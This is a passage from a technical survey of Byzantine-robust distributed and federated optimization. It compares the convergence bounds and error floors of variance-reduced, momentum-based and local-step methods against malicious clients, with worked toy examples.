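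The training target also changes, from one model that is best for the honest clients on average to a different model for each client. That suits a phone keyboard, whose users write differently, but a hospital network that wants a single diagnostic model for new hospitals would still need a head for each one and data to fit it.

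## Convergence proofs for variance-reduced gradients with robust filtering

Client momentum averages many gradients as separate noisy measurements. But much of the noise in a gradient depends only on which data point the client drew. If a client evaluates the same point at two nearby models, the noise is nearly the same, so subtracting one gradient from the other cancels most of it. Variance-reduced methods use this subtraction and can shrink the noise in honest updates faster than momentum does. At best, they match the exact-gradient case, where the guaranteed floor is $\kappa\zeta^2$ (for $B^2=0$).

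Suppose each honest client $i$ holds $m$ data points and draws a batch of $s$ of them per round. Its loss $f_i$ is the average of the per-point losses $f_{i,1},\dots,f_{i,m}$.

### Three low-noise gradient estimates

SAGA uses a stored table. For each data point $j$, the client keeps the gradient it last computed there, at some earlier model $\phi_j$. When it draws point $j$ again, it sends

$$\nabla f_{i,j}(x)-\nabla f_{i,j}(\phi_j)+\frac1m\sum_{l=1}^m\nabla f_{i,l}(\phi_l)$$

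and overwrites entry $j$. Client B of the toy example holds the points 1, 4 and 7. If it fills its table at $x=0$, the entries are −1, −4 and −7, with average −4. At $x=3$ it draws the point 1, whose gradient is now 2, and sends $2-(-1)-4=-1$. This is exactly the full gradient, and the other two points would have given the same message. The table now holds 2, −4 and −7, from two different models, so the next message is no longer exact. At $x=3.75$ it is −2.25, 0.75 or 0.75, depending on the draw. The mean is still the full gradient, −0.25, and the variance is 2, compared with 6 for a plain one-point gradient. As the model settles, the entries catch up with it and the variance goes to zero.

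SAGA needs only one new gradient per round, but the table holds $m$ gradients. For a model with a million parameters and a client with 1,000 points, that is a billion numbers, or about 4 gigabytes. (For linear models such as logistic regression, one number per point is enough, because each gradient is a multiple of the input.)

SARAH and its variant PAGE replace the table with occasional full gradients. With a small probability $p$ the client computes its full gradient, and otherwise it updates its previous estimate:

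$$g_{t+1}=\begin{cases}\nabla f_i(x_{t+1}) & \text{with probability } p,\\[4pt] g_t+\dfrac1s\displaystyle\sum_{j\in\text{batch}}\big(\nabla f_{i,j}(x_{t+1})-\nabla f_{i,j}(x_t)\big) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

If a client has two data points whose gradients are $x$ and $3x$, a one-point gradient has a variance of about 100 near $x=10$. When the model moves from 10 to 9.9, the gradient changes by −0.1 on one point and −0.3 on the other, so a one-point estimate of the change has a variance of only 0.01. These errors add up, so the variance is about 1 after 100 such moves, but a full gradient resets it to zero. With $p=s/m$, full passes require $s$ gradients per round on average and the differences require nearly $2s$, for a total of about $3s$. The client has to store only the previous model and the previous estimate.

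Recursive momentum, also known as MVR or STORM, needs neither a table nor full passes. Let $g_t(x)$ be the gradient at $x$ on the batch drawn in round $t$, and let $\alpha=1-\beta$ be the weight on the newest gradient. The client computes

$$v_t=g_t(x_t)+(1-\alpha)\big(v_{t-1}-g_t(x_{t-1})\big).$$

Plain momentum would use $\alpha\,g_t(x_t)$ as its first term and subtract nothing from $v_{t-1}$. The subtraction brings the old average up to date with the new model. The client computes two gradients per sample on the same batch, and any random image augmentation must be identical for both.

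The noise settles at a variance of order $\alpha\sigma^2$ in both kinds of momentum, but they differ in the error caused by the model's movement. If the model moves a distance $\Delta$ per round, plain momentum lags about $1/\alpha$ rounds behind, which gives a squared error of order $L^2\Delta^2/\alpha^2$. Recursive momentum corrects this lag except for sampling errors, which are independent from round to round and add up to order $\ell^2\Delta^2/\alpha$, where $\ell$ is the smoothness constant of the loss on a single sample. The model can therefore take steps of order $\sqrt\alpha$ instead of $\alpha$, which are ten times as long at $\alpha=0.01$.

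### Byrd-SAGA

Wu and colleagues combined SAGA with the geometric median, in what appears to be the first use of variance reduction against malicious clients. Their method, Byrd-SAGA, works as follows:

1. At the starting model, each honest client computes the gradients of all its points, stores them and sends their average.
2. In every later round, each honest client draws one point, sends the corrected gradient and updates its table.
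3. The server moves the model along the negative geometric median of the messages.

For a strongly convex objective, Wu and colleagues prove that the expected squared distance from the best model falls geometrically to a floor. With $C=(2-2\delta)/(1-2\delta)$, as in the bound for a single round, the floors are

$$\text{Byrd-SAGA: }\frac{10\,C^2\zeta^2}{\mu^2},\qquad \text{plain stochastic gradients: }\frac{4\,C^2(\sigma^2+\zeta^2)}{\mu^2}.$$

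The first expression no longer contains the noise, and the proof for Byrd-SAGA does not require $\sigma^2$ to be finite. If every client holds the same dataset, the error floor is zero.

Because of the constants in the two theorems, Byrd-SAGA has the smaller error bound only if $\sigma^2>1.5\,\zeta^2$. With one malicious client in five, $\mu=1$, noise $\sigma^2=0.9$ and heterogeneity $\zeta^2=0.1$, its error floor is 7.1, compared with 28.4 for the other method. If the noise is 0.1 and the heterogeneity 0.9, its floor rises to 64 and the other stays at 28.4. Byrd-SAGA's larger constant probably comes from the proof, since less noise should not make the median less accurate, but the theorems do not establish a gain when heterogeneity dominates.

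The proof also requires a very small step size, at most $\mu/(4\sqrt5\,m^2CL^2)$. With $m=1{,}000$, $L/\mu=10$ and one malicious client in five, reducing the error by a factor of 2.7 takes 4.8 billion rounds. The same calculation gives 200 rounds for plain stochastic gradients, and ordinary SAGA without attackers needs on the order of $m+L/\mu$, or about 1,000. In their main test on the IJCNN1 dataset, Wu and colleagues used a step size of 0.02, more than 5,000 times the largest value the theorem could allow there.

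Gorbunov, Horváth and colleagues (2022), in *Variance Reduction is an Antidote to Byzantine Workers*, trace the slow rate to bias. The standard analysis of SAGA requires unbiased gradient estimates, and the geometric median produces biased ones. Switching to another known robust rule would not solve this, because all of them are generally biased.

### Byz-VR-MARINA

Gorbunov and colleagues therefore started from SARAH and PAGE, whose estimates are biased even without attackers and whose analysis already allows for bias. A round of their method, Byz-VR-MARINA, runs as follows:

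1. The server sends its current gradient estimate $g_t$ and the result of a biased coin flip. Everyone moves the model to $x_{t+1}=x_t-\eta g_t$.
2. If the coin came up heads, which has probability $p$, each honest client sends its full gradient at $x_{t+1}$.
3. Otherwise, each honest client draws a batch and sends the average change in gradient between $x_t$ and $x_{t+1}$. The server adds its own $g_t$ to every message.
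4. The server applies a robust rule, and the result is $g_{t+1}$.

(Clients may also compress the changes before sending them. The rates below are for the version without compression.)

The proof bounds the noise in changes of gradients, rather than in the gradients themselves, using two constants. $L_{\text{clients}}$ measures how differently the honest clients' full gradients change when the model moves, and $L_{\text{points}}$ measures how differently the gradients of one client's data points change. The variance of a change estimated from $s$ points is at most $L_{\text{points}}^2/s$ times the squared distance moved. For clients A, B and C, both constants are zero, although $\sigma^2=\zeta^2=6$. For the client with gradients $x$ and $3x$, the variance $x^2$ is unbounded, but $L_{\text{points}}=1$.

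A client can also lower $L_{\text{points}}^2$ by a factor of up to $m$ by drawing points in proportion to their smoothness constants and reweighting to compensate. Suppose one point in 1,000 has a very curved loss and the others are nearly flat. Uniform sampling misses that point most of the time and overstates its effect when it is drawn. Gorbunov and colleagues were the first to analyze a robust method with this kind of non-uniform sampling.

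The core of the proof is the inequality

$$f(x_{t+1})\le f(x_t)-\frac\eta2\|\nabla f(x_t)\|^2-\Big(\frac1{2\eta}-\frac L2\Big)\|x_{t+1}-x_t\|^2+\frac\eta2\|g_t-\nabla f(x_t)\|^2 .$$

The last term is the effect of error in the gradient estimate. When clients send changes in their gradients, honest messages differ only in proportion to the distance the model moved, so the squared error that attackers can add is proportional to $\|x_{t+1}-x_t\|^2$. The third term is a negative multiple of the same quantity, and it outweighs the added error when $\eta$ is small enough. The proof therefore holds even if the estimate is biased, as long as the bias shrinks with the length of the steps.

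With identical data and $p=s/m$, the number of rounds needed for a gradient of length $\varepsilon$ is of order

$$\frac{\Delta_0}{\varepsilon^2}\left(L+L_{\text{points}}\sqrt{\frac{\kappa m^2}{s^3}+\frac{m}{s^2(n-b)}}\right).$$

With $m=1{,}000$, $s=10$, $\kappa=0.1$, 90 honest clients and $L_{\text{points}}=L$, the bracket is about $11L$, compared with $L$ for full gradients in every round. Ignoring constants, each client computes about 110 gradients, compared with 1,000 for full-gradient training. With plain averaging and no attackers, it would compute about 13. Under the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition, the error falls geometrically with no floor.

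Halving the gradient norm takes four times as many rounds with Byz-VR-MARINA and 16 times as many with client momentum. Variance reduction therefore becomes faster eventually, but with a large dataset this may take a long time. Up to constants, Byz-VR-MARINA needs fewer rounds than momentum once $\varepsilon^2<\sigma^2\sqrt{\kappa s}/m$. With the numbers above, the squared gradient norm must be below a thousandth of the noise variance.

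### Convergence without tracking clients

Byz-VR-MARINA does not track which client sent each message. If all clients hold the same data, shuffling the messages among them in every round would not change the result. The 2021 theorem implies an error floor of order $\delta\sigma^2/\mu$ for every such permutation-invariant method, but Byz-VR-MARINA has no such floor.

Gorbunov and colleagues resolve the conflict by noting that the theorem assumes clients can obtain only noisy gradients whose variance never falls, whereas with variance reduction the variance of honest messages goes to zero. In the theorem's all-honest case, a tenth of the data values are 10/3 and the rest are 0, while in its attacked case all honest values are 0. If each honest client holds a fixed dataset with these values, its full gradient is $x-\tfrac13$ in the first case and $x$ in the second. Within each case, all honest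 clients send the same vector, so the median is correct without any record of earlier rounds.

Convergence without a floor therefore depends on a fixed dataset that clients can process in full. If new data keep arriving, a client can replace the full gradient with one computed on a large batch of $N$ points, but this leaves noise of variance $\sigma^2/N$ that can mask attacks, and a floor of order $\kappa\sigma^2/N$ returns. Random cropping of images has a similar effect. *Theoretical Foundations of Communication-Efficient, Robust, and Practical Distributed and Federated Optimization* (Malinovskii, 2026) includes an analysis of Byz-VR-MARINA without full-batch gradients.

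### The inflated floor

When clients hold different data, the published theorem for Byz-VR-MARINA gives a floor of $12\,\kappa\zeta^2/p$. (Gorbunov and colleagues write it as $24c\delta\zeta^2/p$, where $c\delta$ corresponds to $\kappa/2$.) The method removes the noise, but with $p=s/m$ the heterogeneity term in its guarantee is $m/s$ times as large as the best possible order, which is a factor of 100 for $m=1{,}000$ and $s=10$. A small $p$ also reduces the share of malicious clients that the theorem tolerates. It requires $\delta<p/(48cB^2)$, which for $c=B^2=1$ and $p=0.01$ means fewer than one malicious client in 4,800.

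Rammal, Gruntkowska and colleagues (2023), in *Communication Compression for Byzantine Robust Learning*, removed the factor by changing a single line of the algorithm. In their Byz-VR-MARINA 2.0, each client adds the change in gradient to its own previous estimate instead of the server's:

$$g_i^{t+1}=g_i^t+\text{estimated change in client } i\text{'s gradient}.$$

In the original method, every honest client builds its next estimate on the server's estimate, which contains whatever the attackers have contributed since the last full gradient. In the new version, honest estimates depend only on honest data. The filter still makes an error in every round, but each error replaces the previous one instead of adding to it. Up to constants, the floor becomes $\kappa\zeta^2/(1-\kappa B^2)$, and the method tolerates up to $1/p$ times as many malicious clients.

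However, the inflated floor seems to come from the proof, not the original algorithm. In the toy example under the mimic attack, with the median as the server's rule, the median is 1.5 away from the honest average when clients send full gradients. In the rounds that follow, all three honest clients report the same change because their losses have the same curvature. The error therefore stays at 1.5 until clients next send full gradients, when it is 1.5 again. The floor is $1.5^2=2.25$ for every $p$, the same as for the median with full gradients in every round.

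The general argument is short. Let $E_t$ be the expected squared error of $g_t$. Gorbunov and colleagues average the filter's error over both kinds of round and multiply the result by $1+2/p$, which keeps the old error from growing when the new one is added. But heterogeneity enters only when clients send full gradients, and in those rounds the old error is discarded, so no multiplication is necessary. Treating the two kinds of round separately gives

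$$E_{t+1}\le\Big(1-\frac p2\Big)E_t+p\,\kappa\zeta^2+\text{terms proportional to }\|x_{t+1}-x_t\|^2 .$$

The heterogeneity part converges to $2\kappa\zeta^2$, and with this value the rest of their proof gives a floor of $2\kappa\zeta^2$ for the unmodified algorithm. The same argument removes the factor $1/p$ from the tolerated share.

The modification does improve the proven speed. In the original method, attackers can push the estimate in the same direction in every round between two full gradients (about 100 rounds in the example), and these small errors add up. With the same numbers as before and all smoothness constants equal, Rammal and colleagues' bounds for clients with different data are about $34\,L\Delta_0/\varepsilon^2$ rounds for the original method and $5.2\,L\Delta_0/\varepsilon^2$ rounds for version 2.0.

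Their second method, Byz-DASHA-PAGE, reaches 2.3. Each client keeps a PAGE estimate of its own gradient and a separate record of what the server has received from it, so that compression errors do not enter the estimate. Clients never have to send an uncompressed message. Without compression, and if both methods start from the same estimates, this record equals the estimate and the method is identical to Byz-VR-MARINA 2.0. The change from 5.2 to 2.3 without compression therefore comes from a sharper analysis.

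Unlike the original, both new methods depend on knowing which client sent each message. They require a stored estimate for every client, and honest messages now differ by $\zeta^2$ in every round instead of only when clients send full gradients. When full gradients are rare and curvature is similar across clients, the original gives attackers fewer chances to exploit heterogeneity.

### Recursive momentum and the methods of 2026

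Full passes are awkward in federated learning. The server's coin flip makes all clients compute them in the same round, so everyone waits for the slowest client or the largest dataset. Karimireddy and colleagues had already avoided this in *Learning from History* by filtering recursive momenta. For identical data, their method reaches a gradient of length $\varepsilon$ in a number of rounds of order

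$$\frac1{\varepsilon^2}+\frac{\sigma\sqrt{\kappa+1/n}}{\sqrt s\,\varepsilon^3},$$

if smoothness constants and the initial loss are left out. Halving the gradient takes eight times as many rounds, which is between the 16 of plain momentum and the four of Byz-VR-MARINA.

Li, Liu and Yi (2026), in *Accelerating Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning with Compressed Communication*, extended this approach to clients with different data and to compressed messages. A round of their methods runs as follows:

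1. The server moves the model along its current estimate and sends out the result.
2. Each honest client draws a sample and updates a momentum $v_i$. This is plain momentum in the method Byz-DM21 and recursive momentum in Byz-VR-DM21.
3. It smooths the result again with a second momentum, $u_i\leftarrow(1-\alpha)u_i+\alpha v_i$.
4. It compresses the difference between $u_i$ and the server's record of $u_i$, for example by keeping only the largest tenth of the entries, and sends that. Client and server both update the record.
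5. The server applies a robust rule to the records.

No step needs a full gradient or a large batch. Leaving out compression and constants, the bound on the average squared gradient after $T$ rounds is

$$\frac{\Delta_0}{\eta T}+(\kappa+1)\,\alpha\sigma^2+\kappa\zeta^2 .$$

The step size $\eta$ can be at most of order $\alpha$ for Byz-DM21 and $\sqrt\alpha$ for Byz-VR-DM21. For Byz-DM21, the best choice, $\alpha\sim T^{-1/2}$, makes the first two terms shrink as $T^{-1/2}$, which corresponds to $\varepsilon^{-4}$ rounds. For Byz-VR-DM21, $\alpha\sim T^{-2/3}$ makes them shrink as $T^{-2/3}$, which corresponds to $\varepsilon^{-3}$ rounds. The floor is the same for both methods and has the best possible order if $\kappa$ does. With a fixed $\alpha$, noise adds another floor for both methods.

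The constants are large, with a heterogeneity term of $32\,\kappa\zeta^2$ in both theorems compared with a proven floor of $\kappa\zeta^2$ for full-gradient descent. The factor $\kappa+1$ is also weaker than hoped, because it does not vanish when $\kappa=0$. A remark in the paper gives a noise term that, when there are no attackers, falls as more clients join, but the theorem as stated does not imply this.

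Li and colleagues prove that the second momentum cuts the variance to about half that of a single momentum when $\alpha$ is small. It also doubles the average delay from about $1/\alpha$ to $2/\alpha$ rounds, so without compression, a single momentum with weight $\alpha/2$ gives the same variance and delay. The benefit is clearer with compression, because a smoother signal changes less from round to round and so loses less when clients compress the changes. In the term that combines noise with compression, the bound has $\alpha^4$, where the bound for an earlier single-momentum method has $\alpha^2$. The floor is also lower than that of Byz-EF21, a method by Rammal and colleagues for the same kind of compression. Byz-EF21 computes full gradients in every round, yet its floor is of order $(\kappa+\sqrt\kappa)\,\zeta^2$. When $\kappa=0.01$, this is $0.11\,\zeta^2$, compared with $0.01\,\zeta^2$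 for the double-momentum method.

Rates of $\varepsilon^{-3}$ and $\varepsilon^{-2}$ are consistent with the lower bound of Shi and colleagues, by which robustness requires on the order of $\kappa\sigma^2/\varepsilon^4$ queries, because they rely on stronger assumptions. The lower bound covers any noise with bounded variance, including noise that changes completely when the model moves slightly. Recursive momentum needs the loss on each sample to be smooth, so that the same sample gives similar noise at neighbouring models. Byz-VR-MARINA and its successors also need a finite dataset. If these conditions fail, subtracting old gradients no longer cancels the noise, and plain momentum is the safer choice.

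Variance reduction may not be necessary to handle compression either. In *Reconciling Communication Compression and Byzantine-Robustness in Distributed Learning*, Gupta, Honsell and colleagues (2026) use ordinary momentum and a compression scheme coordinated across all clients to match the guarantees of Byz-DASHA-PAGE, which they describe as the state of the art for Byzantine-robust learning with compression.

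The table gives floors as squared gradient norms, up to constants and for $B^2=0$, except for Byrd-SAGA. Its floor is a squared distance from the best model and holds only for strongly convex objectives.

| Method | Noise term | Heterogeneity term | Rounds | Memory per client | Full gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Client momentum | $\kappa\alpha\sigma^2$ | $\kappa\zeta^2$ | $\varepsilon^{-4}$ | one vector | never |
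| Byrd-SAGA | none | $C^2\zeta^2/\mu^2$ | $\log(1/\varepsilon)$, with tiny steps | $m$ gradients | once, at the start |
| Recursive momentum (2021) | $\kappa\alpha\sigma^2$ | identical data only | $\varepsilon^{-3}$ | one vector, previous model | never |
| Byz-VR-MARINA | none | $(m/s)\,\kappa\zeta^2$ as published, $\kappa\zeta^2$ by the argument above | $\varepsilon^{-2}$ | previous model and server estimate | with probability $s/m$ |
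| Byz-VR-MARINA 2.0, Byz-DASHA-PAGE | none | $\kappa\zeta^2$ | $\varepsilon^{-2}$ | own estimate, previous model | with probability $s/m$ |
| Byz-DM21 | $(\kappa+1)\alpha\sigma^2$ | $\kappa\zeta^2$ | $\varepsilon^{-4}$ | two momenta, server's record | never |
| Byz-VR-DM21 | $(\kappa+1)\alpha\sigma^2$ | $\kappa\zeta^2$ | $\varepsilon^{-3}$ | two momenta, server's record, previous model | never |

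## Convergence proofs for federated averaging with local steps and client sampling

Momentum and variance-reduced gradients reach their low error floors when every client reports in every round and each report is based on the gradient at a single model. In federated averaging, clients instead take several local steps before they report, which averages out part of the noise but lets their models drift apart. The server also usually receives reports from only a small sample of clients, and malicious clients can form a majority of that sample by chance.

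### What local steps do to honest updates

If a client takes $K$ local steps of size $\gamma$, its update is $-\gamma$ times the sum of $K$ gradients. Suppose the steps are so short that the client's model hardly moves. The noise in $K$ separate draws partly cancels, so it adds only $K\sigma^2$ to the squared spread of the sums. The peculiarities of a client's data push every step the same way, so heterogeneity adds $K^2\zeta^2$. The useful part of the sum is $K$ times the average gradient. Dividing by $K$ to compare the sum with a single gradient gives a squared spread of

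$$\frac{K\sigma^2+K^2\zeta^2}{K^2}=\frac{\sigma^2}{K}+\zeta^2 .$$

With longer steps, drift becomes a problem even without noise or attackers. Take two clients with gradients $x$ and $3(x-4)$. The best shared model is 3. If each client takes ten local steps of size 0.1 per round, the first ends up near 0 and the second near 4, and plain averaging settles at 2.39. With steps of size 0.01 it settles at 2.93, and with 0.001 at 2.993. (Clients A, B and C of the earlier toy example drifted too, but their losses all have the same curvature, so the errors cancelled.)

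### FedRo and its error floor

In *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, Allouah and colleagues analyse FedRo, which is federated averaging with a robust rule in place of the average. In each round the server samples $\hat n$ of the $n$ clients at random and applies a rule that tolerates up to $\hat b$ malicious clients among them. If the server adds the aggregated update to the model without rescaling it, the theorem requires

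$$\gamma\le\frac{1}{36LK}.$$

Ten local steps can then move the model only as far as a single step of size $10\gamma\le1/(36L)$. Over that distance a client's gradient changes by at most about 3% of its length, so all $K$ gradients in a round are nearly what they would be if computed at the same model. For the two clients above, $L=3$ and $K=10$ limit $\gamma$ to about 0.0009.

With a suitable $\gamma$ below this limit, the average squared gradient over $T$ rounds is, up to constants, at most

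$$\sqrt{\frac{L\Delta_0}{\hat nT}\Big(\frac{\sigma^2}{K}+r\zeta^2\Big)}+\left(\frac{L^2\Delta_0^2}{T^2}\Big(\frac{\sigma^2}{K}+\zeta^2\Big)\right)^{1/3}+\frac{L\Delta_0}{T}+\kappa\Big(\frac{\sigma^2}{K}+\zeta^2\Big).$$

The cube root is the cost of drift, and it is zero for $K=1$. It shrinks with $T$ because longer runs use shorter local steps. In the first term, $r$ is close to the share of honest clients that sit out a round. It appears because a different sample each time makes the average gradient fluctuate, which also matters less as training goes on. Only the last term stays. For a rule such as the trimmed mean, whose $\kappa$ is of the order of the tolerated share $\hat b/\hat n$, the floor is of order

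$$\frac{\hat b}{\hat n}\Big(\frac{\sigma^2}{K}+\zeta^2\Big).$$

For a tolerated share of 0.2, noise $\sigma^2=10$ and heterogeneity $\zeta^2=1$, the floor is 2.2 with one local step and 0.4 with ten. It cannot fall below 0.2, however many local steps are used. Once the number of local steps $K$ exceeds $\sigma^2/\zeta^2$, heterogeneity makes up most of the floor and further steps reduce it little.

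The constants in the theorem are far less favourable. Its floor is $165\kappa(\sigma^2/K+6\zeta^2)$, which is about 7,000 for one local step and 3,100 for ten, using the known bound on the trimmed mean's $\kappa$ at a share of 0.2. The theorem establishes how the floor depends on $K$ but does not predict its size. In image tests, accuracy against the stronger attacks also rose with $K$.

In FedRo's guarantee, local steps only average noise, so they also have no advantage over larger batches. If a client instead computes $K$ gradients at the model it received and takes one step $K$ times as long, the same theorem applies with one local step and noise $\sigma^2/K$. The floor and the amount of computation stay the same, and the drift term disappears. Local steps can do better when nobody attacks, since Malinovskii proves that they can reduce the number of communication rounds in a method called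 ProxSkip.

### Bounds in which more local steps do not help

An earlier analysis led to the opposite conclusion about $K$. Data and Diggavi (2020), in *Byzantine-Resilient High-Dimensional Federated Learning*, combined local steps, sampling and different data at each client with a spectral filter at the server. For one-point gradients, their error is at least of order

$$K\sigma^2\Big(1+\frac d{\hat n}\Big)+K\zeta_{\max}^2,$$

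where $d$ is the number of parameters and $\zeta_{\max}^2$ bounds the squared distance of every client's gradient from the average. With $\sigma^2=10$ and $\zeta_{\max}^2=1$, and leaving out the factor with $d$, the error is 11 for one local step and 110 for ten. Neither term shrinks as malicious clients become rarer, and Allouah and colleagues point out that an error of order $K(\sigma^2+\zeta^2)$ remains even when there are none.

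The algorithms are similar, so most of the difference comes from how the analyses model an update. FedRo's proof treats it as an average of $K$ gradients with mostly independent noise, and its step sizes keep the clients' models close together. Bounding the noise as though it pushed all $K$ steps in the same direction instead gives the sum of $K$ gradients a squared spread of up to $K^2(\sigma^2+\zeta^2)$. Dividing that by $K$ instead of $K^2$ gives exactly the growth in the older bound. The older method also uses a fixed step size, so the effect of drift does not fade during training.

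Zuo, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Byzantine-resilient Federated Learning With Adaptivity to Data Heterogeneity*, have each client report the average of its local gradients and aggregate these with a geometric median. In their method, RAGA, the number of local steps affects only a term that disappears with training. With $C=(2-2\delta)/(1-2\delta)$ and an exactly computed median, the floor is

$$C^2\,(2\sigma^2+4\zeta^2),$$

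if $\zeta^2$ here bounds every client's squared distance from the average. More local steps neither raise this floor nor lower it. The missing factor $1/K$ seems to be a weakness of the proof, since the average of $K$ separately drawn gradients has noise of only $\sigma^2/K$. RAGA weights clients by the size of their datasets, so $\delta$ is the malicious clients' share of the data, which must be below one half. But a server that cannot see the data may have to take each client's word for how much it holds. The proof also assumes that gradients have bounded length, which is not true of a simple quadratic loss.

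### How many clients to sample

Suppose 10% of a large population of clients is malicious and the server samples five clients per round. The chance that at least three of the five are malicious is 0.86%, so over 1,000 rounds this happens about nine times on average. A single such round can ruin the model, because the attackers then control the output of the aggregation rule.

Data and Diggavi exclude the problem by assumption. They require fewer than a quarter of the sampled clients to be malicious even in the worst possible sample, so a server that samples 100 clients could face at most 24 malicious ones in the entire population. Allouah and colleagues instead calculate how large a random sample has to be. The chance that the malicious share of a sample exceeds $\hat b/\hat n$ is at most $e^{-\hat nD}$, where

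$$D=\frac{\hat b}{\hat n}\ln\frac{\hat b/\hat n}{b/n}+\Big(1-\frac{\hat b}{\hat n}\Big)\ln\frac{1-\hat b/\hat n}{1-b/n}$$

measures how far the tolerated share is from the true one. Adding up this chance over $T$ rounds shows that the limit holds throughout training with probability at least $p$ if

$$\hat n\ge\frac1D\,\ln\frac{T}{1-p}.$$

If 10% of the population is malicious and the rule tolerates 30%, then $D\approx0.154$. For 1,000 rounds and 99% confidence, the logarithm is 11.5, so the server needs about 75 clients per round. This number does not depend on the total number of clients, except that sampling all of them is always enough. Training for 10,000 rounds requires about 15 more clients per round.

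A larger sample lets the server choose a rule that tolerates a smaller share. For the same 10% and the same confidence, the condition gives:

| Clients sampled | Malicious clients to tolerate | Share | Lowest possible κ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 | 13 | 46% | 6.5 |
| 75 | 23 | 31% | 0.79 |
| 200 | 44 | 22% | 0.39 |
| 389 | 71 | 18% | 0.29 |
| 1,000 | 149 | 15% | 0.21 |
| everyone | 10% of all clients | 10% | 0.125 |

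(The last column is $\hat b/(\hat n-2\hat b)$, the lower limit for any rule.)

Allouah and colleagues give formulas for two sample sizes. The smaller size, 28 here, is enough for an honest majority in every round. At the larger size, 389, the tolerated share of attackers is within a constant factor of the true share, and they describe diminishing returns beyond it. Going from 28 to 75 clients cuts the lowest possible coefficient by seven eighths, while going from 389 to 1,000 cuts it by a quarter. A larger sample always improves the leading term in the error when there are no attackers. When there are attackers, it still speeds up training but hardly lowers the error floor.

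They also prove that if samples are smaller than the lower threshold by more than a constant factor, malicious clients will probably be a majority in some round. They conclude that any algorithm with uniform sampling must then fail. This conclusion is too strong, because a server can tolerate such a round if it limits the damage or uses reports from earlier rounds.

### Misjudging the number of malicious clients

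The server has to choose $\hat b$ without knowing how many clients are malicious. Chen, Zhang and Huang (2025), in *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning*, work out how much a wrong guess harms FedRo when all clients take part and use full gradients.

If the guess at the number of attackers is too low, some robust rules give no protection. For instance, a trimmed mean that drops one value at each end cannot stop two attackers who both send enormous values. Chen and colleagues prove that training can then diverge from any starting point and with any constant step size, even on problems that satisfy the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition.

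If the guess is too high, the server ignores honest clients. As in the earlier example with nine zeros and a one, a rule set for $\hat b$ malicious clients has to return 0 when $\hat b$ clients send 1 and the rest send 0. But if only $b$ clients are malicious and they are among those that sent 0, the honest average is $q=\hat b/(n-b)$. The squared error is $q^2$ and the honest spread is $q(1-q)$, so

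$$\kappa\ge\frac{q}{1-q}=\frac{\hat b}{n-b-\hat b}.$$

Chen and colleagues prove that this is the right order of magnitude. Krum after nearest-neighbor mixing has a coefficient at most 84 times as large, and FedRo's floor is of the same order times $\zeta^2$. With 100 clients, 10 of them malicious, the lower limit is 0.125 if the number of malicious clients is guessed correctly, 0.29 if the guess is 20 and 0.8 if it is 40. If the guess is 20 and no clients are malicious, the limit is still 0.25.

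They also trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10 photographs with 16 clients, four of which sent random noise. On very uneven data, a trimmed mean set for three malicious clients reached 11% accuracy, about the same as guessing. It reached 55% when set for four and 44% when set for seven. On nearly even data, the same overestimate lowered accuracy by less than two points (76% to 74%). This matches the theory, in which the harm from overestimating is proportional to heterogeneity.

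Sampling makes the number of malicious clients vary between rounds, so with 75 clients per round the server has to prepare for 23 malicious ones, although a typical round has seven or eight. In a round with eight, the lower limit on $\kappa$ is $23/(75-8-23)\approx0.52$, compared with 0.14 if the server knew the number in each round. FedRo's analysis assumes 23 malicious clients in every round, which raises the limit to 0.79. That assumption makes the limit somewhat pessimistic, but most of the increase from 0.14 remains without it, because the server still doesn't know how many malicious clients it has sampled.

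### The noise that FedRo leaves

FedRo's floor contains $\kappa\sigma^2/K$, while the lower bound that holds for every method contains only a heterogeneity term. Allouah and colleagues say that FedRo cannot avoid the noise term because its server ignores which client sent each update and its clients do not reuse earlier gradients. They leave open whether another method could remove the term in the federated setting.

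Client momentum is hard to use with sampling because each client has little recent history. If a server samples 100 of 10,000 clients per round, each takes part about ten times in 1,000 rounds. Averaging 100 gradients from one client would then take about 10,000 rounds, and by that time the model would have moved far from where most of them were computed.

Clients with little data can remove the noise more easily. If a client holds 50 examples and takes 50 small local steps, one on each example, its update is very nearly a multiple of its full gradient. FedRo's theorem does not cover this case because it assumes each step draws an example independently. Chen and colleagues let clients use the full gradient in every local step and obtain a floor of $90\kappa\zeta^2$ with no noise term. The open problem therefore matters mainly for clients that have more data than they can process in one round,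 or whose data keep changing.

### Clipped gradient differences

In *Byzantine Robustness and Partial Participation Can Be Achieved at Once*, Malinovsky, Richtárik and colleagues (2023) keep the memory at the server, so it does not matter how rarely a client takes part. They adapt Byz-VR-MARINA, in which clients send full gradients with a small probability $p$ and otherwise send only the change in gradient between $x_t$ and $x_{t+1}$. In their version, the full gradients come from a large sample of clients and the changes from a small one. Before aggregating the changes, the server clips any whose norm exceeds a set multiple of $\|x_{t+1}-x_t\|$ to that multiple.

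A newly sampled client needs two successive models from the server but none of its own past gradients. Without compression, the server never shortens an honest client's change if the multiple that sets the clipping length is at least the smoothness constant of the loss on a single data point. Malicious clients can shift the estimate only in proportion to the distance the model has just moved, even if they make up the entire sample. Malinovsky and colleagues can therefore prove convergence even when the server samples a single client in ordinary rounds.

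In the rounds with full gradients, nothing limits the length of a message, so the large sample still needs an honest majority. But with $p=0.01$, only about ten of 1,000 rounds use full gradients, so the earlier condition requires 45 clients instead of 75.

Allouah and colleagues object that the proven floor is of order $\zeta^2/p$, so it grows as the large rounds become rarer. The published bound for Byz-VR-MARINA has the same factor, which again seems to come from the proof, because heterogeneity enters the estimate directly only in the large rounds. In a 2026 thesis, Malinovskii adds a simplified version of the method with a better floor.

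Otsuka and colleagues raise a practical objection that is harder to answer. The method needs full gradients or very large batches, which are inefficient in deep learning, and this kind of variance reduction is known to work poorly there. Malinovsky and colleagues also suggest adding clipping to any robust method, including momentum, but the momentum version has no convergence proof.

### Delayed momentum aggregation

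Otsuka and colleagues let the server remember every client instead. Their method, DeMoA, stores one momentum $m_i$ per client and applies the robust rule to all $n$ of them in every round, including those of clients that did not take part. Malicious clients are then always the same minority, whoever the server happens to sample. If each client takes part with probability $p$, the update is

$$m_i\leftarrow\begin{cases}(1-\alpha p)\,m_i+\alpha\,g_i&\text{if client } i \text{ takes part,}\\(1-\alpha p)\,m_i&\text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

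On average, this is ordinary momentum with weight $\alpha p$ on the newest gradient. Leaving an absent client's momentum unchanged would add variance, because the amount of old momentum carried over each round would then be random.

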